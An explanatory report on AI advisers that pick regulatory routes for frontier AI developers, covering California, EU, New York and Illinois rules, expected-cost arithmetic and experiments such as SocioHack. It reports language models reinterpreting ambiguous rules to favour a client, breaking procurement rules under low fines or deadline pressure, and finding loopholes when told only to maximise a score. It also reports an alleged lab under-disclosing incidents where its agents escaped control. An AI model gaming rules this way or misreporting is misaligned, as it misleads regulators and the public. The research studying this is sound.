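# AI systems that help their developers choose among regulators, approval pathways and filing categories

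## The decisions a company makes before a regulator reviews its product

Banks, medical device makers and developers of advanced AI models all make several decisions before their regulators see anything. AI systems can now help with those decisions. Suppose a company that trains large AI models plans to release an updated version of one next week. California law requires such a company to publish a new safety report whenever it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. An employee on the compliance team gives the company's own model the test results, a list of the changes and the text of the law, and asks whether the update needs a report. The model's answer is no, and the company releases the update without one.

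The AI adviser's answer that no new report is due may well be right, since many updates are small. But the adviser is the kind of product that the law regulates, and possibly the very model that the company is about to update. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a general account of how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. They don't have to file their reasons in a particular case, so they can decide that no report is due without giving the state anything to check.

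A compliance-automating AI is an AI system that does regulatory work such as testing, drafting reports, classifying changes and corresponding with regulators. It helps produce submissions, which are anything a company files or publishes to meet a regulatory duty, including safety frameworks and reports on individual models.

### Four decisions inside one question

The company has to settle which rules apply and which regulator enforces them before it can tell whether the update needs a report. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company near the threshold must work out which training runs to add together. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in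 the previous calendar year. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but a large developer must still send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The company must also choose what to compare the product with. "Modified" could mean changed since last month's version, or since the last model the company published a report on. Medical device makers in the United States face the same choice under 510(k) clearance, which allows a device to be marketed if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

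The company must also decide whether the change counts as new. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain the test in their own frameworks, so the company answers the employee's question by a standard it wrote.

Last, someone has to decide how to measure the risk, including which tests to use, how hard to push the model in them, and what score makes a capability dangerous. Here too, SB 53 relies on the developer, which defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Banks have similar freedom when their supervisors let them use internal risk models to calculate the capital they must hold. Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53's reliance on developers in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law. The report argues that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their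 own risk management and then check what they claim about it.

These decisions depend on one another. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as substantially modified once its score on a cyberattack test rises by ten points, and each monthly update adds four. If the company compares each update with the previous month's version, none needs a report, but if it compares each with the last model it reported, the third update does. A route is one combination of such choices: a jurisdiction, an approval pathway, a comparison product, and a description of the product or change. Most products have more than one possible route, and some routes require much less work than others.

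### From compliance to misrepresentation

Choosing among routes is ordinary business, and some ways of doing it are fraudulent. Four kinds of conduct need separate names.

Compliance means doing what the applicable rule requires. The developer tests its update, finds that the score has risen by twelve points, and publishes a report.

When a product qualifies for two routes, the company can lawfully choose the less demanding one. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that AI developers can sign to show they meet their legal duties, offers such a choice. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, signatories must bring in independent external evaluators unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer can therefore release a modest new model without an outside evaluation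 by showing that it is comparable in safety to a safe reference model, which is an earlier model whose risk assessment has been accepted.

A developer exploits a loophole when it follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, it could split one large upgrade into monthly four-point pieces so that none reaches the ten-point threshold for a report. It would then comply with its framework as written, but the public would never get a report on a model that had become far more capable.

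Misrepresentation means giving the regulator or the public a false or misleading account of the facts. One example is a developer whose tests show a rise of twelve points but whose submission reports a rise of six.

Regulatory arbitrage, a term from finance, means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without changing the activity's substance. Some arbitrage is a choice that lawmakers foresaw and accepted, and some is loophole use. Lawmakers can also anticipate a manoeuvre and block it. California's statute, for example, counts the revenue of all affiliates toward its $500 million threshold, so a large company can't stay under it by moving its model training into a small subsidiary.

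Distinguishing a lawful lighter route from a loophole is harder than identifying misrepresentation, because it depends on what a rule is for. The frontier AI rules give some guidance. California's legislature directed that SB 53 "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Signatories of the EU Code likewise accept that its terms take their meaning from the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that relies on a literal reading, such as the developer with the four-point updates, may therefore find that a court or regulator interprets the rule by its purpose and treats the company's conduct as a violation.

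SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large frontier developers from misleading others about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The statute does not address whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI model's answer.

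In February 2026 an AI watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman had described the model as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's own framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was over what that framework required, so it concerned classification more than hidden facts.

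The second dispute is about candour. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. These are allegations, and the attorney general brought them under California's general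 laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so duties of honesty do not come only from AI statutes.

### Why lighter routes exist

Lawmakers usually create lighter routes on purpose, for products or companies that they expect to cause less harm, so a company that takes one is not necessarily evading regulation. The findings at the start of SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the law's revenue threshold serves that aim. Under the EU Code's principle of proportionality, the depth of assessment and reporting should match the risk, and developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms.

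The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, recommends signing the Code, telling developers that this will reduce their administrative burden and give them more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

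California's rules on incident reports include a similar option. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but it violates the California statute if it fails to meet that standard.

Lighter routes can also help the regulator. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the EU's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A unit of that size cannot examine hundreds of models closely, and reviewing harmless updates would leave it less time for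 dangerous ones.

All of this assumes that the product's risk is low enough to justify the lighter treatment. The drafters intended the exemption from outside evaluation for new models that developers have honestly shown to be no more dangerous than an assessed one. If a developer picks the comparison or the test because it yields that result, the paperwork may look the same, but the exemption covers a product it wasn't meant for.

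### The rules for frontier AI in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for the developers of the most capable models. The table gives their basic content.

| Rules | Companies covered | Main submissions | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notification, safety framework, model report, serious-incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
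| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Safety framework, incident reports | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
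| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, annual independent audit | The public; state authorities | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

The EU has the most extensive rules for the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a systemic-risk model, and must assess and mitigate the risks. Under the Code, it confirms its safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it completes a full risk assessment before release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission (2026) lists powers to demand information and access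 to a model, require mitigation, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It describes technical dialogue with companies as its first choice, with the formal powers in reserve. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives €15 million as the alternative to the percentage fine. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

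The EU has also been working on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

SB 53 works mainly through publication. A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a model, and may include it in the "system card" that companies already publish with new models. Every frontier developer must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they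 have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Only the attorney general can sue for the statute's civil penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its required transparency report faces no fine under that clause.

Older summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) can mislead because the act has changed a good deal since the legislature first passed it. The original bill applied to companies that spent over $100 million on computing power and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to California's law and cut the penalties to the figures in the table.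 New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins (2026) says has no equivalent in California or New York. The audits and the duty to maintain a framework begin a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

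Lawyers disagree about how the three state laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. "National framework" is the better description for most purposes, because the laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audits (DLA Piper, 2026), and a developer that releases a model nationwide will face all three.

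Congress could still replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. President Trump's administration has pressed for a "minimally burdensome" one and published its proposed framework in March 2026, after two attempts in Congress had failed (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). The Justice Department has a task force to challenge state laws in court, but according to the law firm Baker Botts, companies' obligations don't change unless the Commerce Department first refers a law, the Justice Department then sues, and a court grants an injunction. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but that case concerns a law on algorithmic discrimination, not frontier safety.

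Two drafts in Congress went further. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan proposal to pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December neither had become law. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, so a single act of Congress could change which regulator an American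 developer answers to.

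## How an AI system searches for the lightest route, and what experiments show

A developer that releases a model in Europe and across the United States faces several sets of rules, each with its own thresholds and exemptions, so it has many possible routes. For example, three candidate comparison models, four ways of describing an update and two release plans make 24 combinations. A small compliance team would look closely at a few of these, while an AI system can work through all 24 and repeat the search whenever the product changes.

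### The steps of the search

The search starts by turning legal text into conditions that a program can check. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rewrite legal provisions as short programs. Each program checks separately whether a provision applies to a case and whether the case complies. A language model scores the program for gaps and faulty logic, and the system revises it for up to ten rounds. In one Korean privacy case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but did not disclose this until October 2021. A model reasoning in ordinary prose found the agency compliant because it had made the disclosure, while the program detected the 16-month delay. On the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and the Korean privacy law, the method beat competing methods by 3.1 to 12.3 points on F1, a score that falls with both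 missed violations and false alarms.

Kim and colleagues designed the method to check compliance, but a company could use the same programs to look for facts under which a demanding provision does not apply. SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue convert easily into numerical comparisons, but the AI system has to interpret an undefined term such as "substantially modified." It can try several readings and keep the one that leads to the lighter route.

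Some language models choose readings this way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to act as a tax agent and keep the client's bill low. The tax rule joined three conditions with "and" and "or" but no comma, so the rate depended on how the reader grouped them. The researchers then swapped the two rates. If a model always grouped the words the same way, its client would pay the higher rate half the time, while a model that used the loophole would change its reading to suit the client. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a large Qwen model did this more than the others, and a family of reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 did not. In 318 of 480 trials of a related test, a Llama model that had to hand over "some" of its objects gave just one, although it could correctly say that the user wanted more. These models are now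 old, but they needed no training in law to behave this way.

Once the rules are in a usable form, the system lists routes, estimates what each one costs and ranks them. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a working example for corporate tax. They wrote a selection of company and tax laws as formal rules and gave a search program three moves: create a subsidiary, license a patent or transfer it. The program scored each company structure by its after-tax profit minus its setup cost. The researchers set up the search to collect both highly profitable and average structures so they could compare them.

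The researchers fixed the revenue that the group earned in each country, so among structures that operated in all of them, only the legal arrangement could change the profit. Profits still differed sharply. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law, and further analysis recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a form of regulatory arbitrage that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. But Fratrič and colleagues picked the laws with that scheme in mind. They also found that language models were still poor at translating new legal text into formal rules, a step they call the main bottleneck. The search used a simple, general-purpose method.

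The last step is to draft an argument for the chosen route, such as a memo explaining why an update needs no new report. AI systems are weaker at this than their fluent prose suggests. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a test of legal work with documents and spreadsheets, the best model passed 27.08% of tasks as of 19 November. The marking is strict, though. In Artificial Analysis' version of the test, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), a task counts only if the work meets every criterion, so a memo that a lawyer could repair in an hour would fail. The leading model's attempts cost $10.55 each and took about half an hour, so a company could commission drafts for 100 routes for roughly $1,000 and have a lawyer finish the best one.

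### What each route costs

A simple formula covers the estimate and the ranking:

**expected cost = filing cost + (delay × value per month) + (chance of a penalty × penalty)**

Take an invented company whose new product would bring in $10 million a month. It has three routes.

| Route | Filing cost | Delay | Cost of delay | Expected penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $2 million | 12 months | $120 million | None | $122 million |
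| Filing that compares the product with an earlier one | $0.3 million | 4 months | $40 million | None | $40.3 million |
| Internal memo concluding that no filing is needed | $0.02 million | None | None | 10% × $1 million = $0.1 million | $0.12 million |

The memo costs about a thousandth as much as the full review. Nearly all of the difference comes from delay, which makes up more than 98% of the cost of either filing. Even if the regulator caught every such memo, the memo would still cost only $1.02 million, so better detection alone would not change the ranking. At a 10% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed about $403 million to make the comparison filing cheaper than the memo.

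A $300 million fine alone, similar to the EU maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover, would raise the memo's expected cost to $30.02 million, which is still the lowest. If the regulator could also take the product off the market for the 12 months that a full review takes, a 10% chance of that would add $12 million. The memo's expected cost would then be $42.02 million, more than that of the comparison filing.

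The formula also treats breaking the law as an option a company can pay for. A lawful process would discard every route for which the product does not honestly qualify before comparing costs. If the update needs a filing, the memo should not be in the table. An AI system told only to minimise cost has no reason to remove it.

Telling an AI system the penalty for breaking a rule can make it more willing to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up 12 models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance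 fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the instructions described a likely audit and a large fine.

Time pressure had a stronger effect than the fine. With a neutrally worded rule, a small fine and a user who stressed a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model. The task was buying printer toner, which is very different from deciding whether to file a safety report, and each figure for a single condition rests on at most 25 trials. Still, the experiment's two pressures, a modest fine and an urgent deadline, are the same ones that make the memo so cheap in the table. Okamoto and colleagues also found that the model mentioned the rule in its answer in 96% of violations,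 so a person who read the answer would usually have seen the conflict.

### How well models judge compliance

An AI system estimates the 10% chance of a penalty by judging whether a regulator would accept the route, usually from documents the company itself wrote.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) measured this skill for the EU AI Act. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation of one article of the act. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median human score.

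The best models came close to the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with them was 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and its scores were within one point of theirs on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Some other models were too lenient. The small model o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower one on 1.7%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency, but its scores then matched the experts' less well on every other measure.

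Agreement among the experts was also only moderate, at 0.651 on a different scale that also runs up to 1, and two of the six leaned strongly in opposite directions. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. No court had yet interpreted the relevant articles, so nobody could say for certain who was right. A high score on AIReg-Bench therefore means that a model rates invented documents much as a typical legal reader would, which is useful but does not show that it can predict a regulator's decision. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to score well with an AI assessor.

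Tax research shows leniency more clearly because the researchers built cases that had a right answer. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, mostly from a public list kept by the tax authority. They then replaced one step in each so that the strategy could not work and a tax lawyer would reject it. When asked whether the broken strategies were potentially "viable", Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and o3 12. All three models rejected every strategy when asked whether it was "correct", but the researchers had revised the broken steps until that happened.

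The wording matters because "viable" corresponds to a real legal standard. In US tax law, a taxpayer who discloses a position can often avoid penalties if the position has a "reasonable basis", even if it would lose in court. A compliance employee who asks an AI system whether the company could argue that no report is due is asking whether that position is viable, and is likely to get a yes.

### Why the best-looking route disappoints

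Even an adviser with no leniency will mislead a company that asks it to compare many routes and then takes the one it rates highest. Selection causes this, because each estimate contains some error and the route with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error happened to be favourable.

Suppose that *n* routes are equally acceptable to the regulator, with a true acceptability of *a*. The adviser's estimate for route *i* is

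estimate*ᵢ* = *a* + σ*zᵢ*

where σ is the typical size of the error and the *zᵢ* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each estimate is right on average. But the company picks the largest one, and the largest of several draws is not zero on average. It is about 0.56 for two routes, 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. So the best of ten equally good routes looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

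The effect on the cost formula can be large. Suppose every route carries a true 20% chance of a penalty, and the adviser's estimates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest of ten estimates will be about 12% on average, and the lowest of 100 about 7.5%. The company will believe that its search has found a much safer route, even though all the routes are equally risky.

The AIReg-Bench results give a rough idea of how large such errors are in practice. GPT-5 had the smallest average error, differing from the experts' scores by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 5. If its errors followed a normal distribution, their standard deviation would be about 0.56 points, and the highest-scoring of 100 equally compliant documents would be rated about 1.4 points too high.

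Routes differ in quality, so part of the top-ranked route's estimated lead is usually real. If the true differences between routes are as large as the errors in the estimates, about half of the lead is real. The errors may also be correlated, because a model that misreads a definition will probably misread it for every route that depends on it. This reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest estimate, but it leaves all the estimates wrong in the same direction. A second opinion on the chosen route removes the selection error only if the second adviser makes different mistakes, and the same model may repeat its mistakes when asked again.

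Selection error grows slowly with the number of routes, but AI lets a team that once compared three routes compare 300 with little extra work. Unless the team also becomes more sceptical of the top-ranked route, it will become more confident without judging any better.

### Models that researchers asked to find loopholes

The discussion so far assumes that the lighter routes are already on the list. Several groups have tested whether models can find lighter routes that nobody has pointed out.

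For each of the 36 tax strategies, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models the legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goals, and asked them to devise their own strategy. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that would work as written, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven. One of o1-preview's strategies, which combined existing rules on pooled funds and offsetting contracts in an unexpected way, appears to be new. The researchers found nothing like it in court decisions or tax authority documents.

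The expert gave most of o1-preview's answers either the top grade or a zero, and other models were poor at telling the two apart. When newer models graded a sample of the same strategies, their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48 for the three reasoning models). A company using such a system in 2025 would have needed an expensive human expert to find the few good ideas. Blair-Stanek and colleagues withheld 31 of the 36 strategies from publication, partly to keep them from people who want to use AI to avoid tax.

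Other tests from the same period found much less ability. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation, for example by changing a definition so that conduct most people would expect to be illegal fell outside the act. Models received the original and altered texts and had to identify the flaw. The best of six models, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time. The margin of error was larger than the score, and a model that found a real flaw other than the planted one got no credit.

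These models are well over a year old, so the results provide little evidence of what the best systems can do in December 2026. In both studies, the researchers also told the models to look for a strategy or a flaw, and an employee who makes such a request knows what they are asking for. It would be more troubling if a model found loopholes when told only to get a good result.

### SocioHack

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested that possibility. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. Thirty-two are historical. For these, the researchers took real regulations that lawmakers or regulators had later amended to address loopholes, and removed the amendments. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted in invented regulations. The last 20 move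 the synthetic systems to fictional settings, such as magical academies, so that a model could not rely on its memory of real institutions.

In each system the model plays a role, such as a traveller buying an airline ticket. It reads the rules and the points each outcome earns, then writes a plan for getting a high score. The instructions don't mention loopholes. A second model, acting as the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and awards the points. The first model isn't given the list of actions or the formulas that link actions to consequences, so it can't try combinations until one scores well.

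The main experiment used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and the training adjusts it to produce more of what scored well. The reward worked as follows:

- A plan that broke a current rule patch or made no sense earned nothing.
- A valid plan earned half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far.
- Each valid plan also earned up to one more point according to its rank among the other plans in its group.

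After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules. For each rule system, the model wrote six plans in each of ten training rounds, 60 in total.

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that had the same budget of 60 plans but left the model unchanged. Best-of-N had the model write all 60 plans at once. Repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of patches between rounds. Evolutionary search combined and altered the highest-scoring plans. In the table, recall is the share of the known amendments for which a method found the matching loophole, and precision is the share of its plans that matched a known amendment.

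| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, which the paper emphasises, but not on the other two sets. On the fictional rules, best-of-N beat it by more than eight points. On the historical rules, best-of-N recovered 53.75% of the amendments with no extra training. For a company using an AI adviser, this matters more than the gain from training. A model with a score to maximise and 60 attempts finds most of what the trained model finds, so an ordinary assistant told to minimise delay might behave similarly.

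The headline figure needs some care because the historical loopholes were all public knowledge, and the model may have read about them during its original training. The fictional rules control for this, and recall of about 52% on them suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. Broad plans also tend to score better. One single-paragraph plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten real amendments in its area. The trained model's plans for the historical rules averaged 2.59 on a four-point specificity scale, where 2 means that the plan names a relevant rule and 3 means that it identifies the exact gap. Many of the "rediscovered" loopholes were therefore closer to good hints than to usable schemes.

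The main experiment used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment on four other openly available models. Recall on the historical rules ranged from 46.25% to 51.88%. The first plan each model found matched a real amendment 87.5% to 96.9% of the time.

**Refusal and self-criticism.** When the researchers directly told the model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high score, it almost never refused, even though its plans used the same kinds of loophole. The model also refused direct requests far more often for the synthetic rules than for their fictional versions, which contained the same loopholes in less realistic language. When the researchers later asked the model to review the loopholes found in training, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It caught those with obvious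 legal or ethical overtones but missed those that depended on procedure or on how several institutions interact.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. In the cost formula, raising the penalty does little when the chance of incurring it is close to zero, and a plan that stays within the wording of the rules may never incur one. Changing the training method worked somewhat better. In three high-stakes systems, making the model's output less random cut average recall from 70% to 57%, the largest reduction from any setting the researchers tried.

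The researchers extended training from ten rounds to 100 in five of the historical systems. New loopholes kept appearing as earlier ones were patched, between 12 and 65 in each system, and later plans often kept the same underlying trick while adopting the language of the patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that many patches blocked a particular wording but left the mechanism intact. The patches still had some effect. Scores peaked early and then declined in four of the five systems, and no plan passed in the final round in four of the five.

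Some of the patches matched real reforms. In a simulation of US drug-patent rules, the first patch matched a change Congress made in 2003, the next ones matched limits the Supreme Court set in 2013, and later ones resembled bills Congress has not passed. Lawmakers could use such a system to test a rule before adopting it.

### From simulated rules to real filings

SocioHack replaces the regulator with two language models, a simulator that scores plans and a model that decides whether a plan matches a historical amendment. Human reviewers agreed with the matching model on 93 of 100 sampled pairs and accepted 89.8% of the simulator's readings of what a plan proposed to do. When the trained model had to predict which of two plans would score higher, it was right only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, so its plans were probably not just tricks for getting high scores from the simulator.

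The scoring was reasonably sound, but it measured plans, not actual filings. A match with an old amendment means that the plan targeted a weakness that someone in authority later thought worth fixing. No regulator read the plan, asked for the test data behind it or rejected it. A real official can also interpret a rule by its purpose, so a plan that succeeds against fixed wording may still fail. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage, and note that they did not test closed frontier models, agents that use tools, human review or monitoring after deployment.

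The simulations also can't show what a company would do with the advice. The simulated actor only maximizes points. A real compliance officer may reject the lightest route out of concern about a lawsuit, the company's reputation with the regulator or the harm the product could do. The officer may also accept it without reading the memo closely, because the memo is well written and the launch is close. The share of real filings that AI advice has changed is unknown. The direction of the change is also unknown, since the same tools can remind a busy team to file a report it would have forgotten.

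Finding out would require records of the routes the AI system considered, its estimates for each, the route the company chose and what the regulator later decided.

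## Choosing which regulator and which rules apply

An American bank picks its supervisor when it picks its charter, the licence under which it operates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks with a national charter. State banking departments supervise state-chartered banks alongside a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Until 2011, a home-loan lender could also become a thrift, or savings institution, under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks can switch charters and keep much the same business. Economists have studied these switches closely, but frontier AI law is too new to have a comparable record.

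### Countrywide's change of supervisor

Countrywide Financial, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, became a thrift in 2007. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the official inquiry into the financial crisis for the reasons. The Comptroller's office had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had expressed doubts about option adjustable-rate mortgages. These loans let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so their debt could grow each month.

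The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, which gave it a reason to welcome a large lender like Countrywide. But it had little time to affect Countrywide, which was short of cash by August 2007 and was bought by Bank of America the following year. Many of Countrywide's worst loans also dated from before the conversion. The case is therefore poor evidence of how softer supervision affects a bank, although it does help explain why one company switched regulators.

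### The same bank under two examiners

Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that could not choose their supervisor. When banks can choose, those that expect trouble may seek out a lenient supervisor, so comparing banks under strict and lenient supervisors doesn't isolate the supervisor's effect. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, federal and state examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Both apply the same rules and give a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and hold up its mergers.

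The researchers took examination records from 1996 to 2010 and estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

**rating = the bank's usual level + effect of the quarter + β × federal + error**

The variable *federal* equals 1 when a federal agency led the examination and 0 when the state did. The equation compares each bank with itself, so β is the average change in a bank's rating when the examiner changes from state to federal.

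Federal examiners rated banks more harshly than state examiners did, by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own rating. They issued 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Most examinations did not change the rating. A bank's first federal examination made a downgrade about seven percentage points more likely than an upgrade, and the next state examination reversed about five points of that.

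During federal turns, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, although each effect was small. Their lending grew at the same rate under both sets of examiners. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the true difference between the examiners may be larger than the estimate.

These results don't show whether federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too soft, but bank failures suggest the latter. In states where the failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider. A bank whose own gap had been one standard deviation wider in the past was also 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. That estimate controls for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction.

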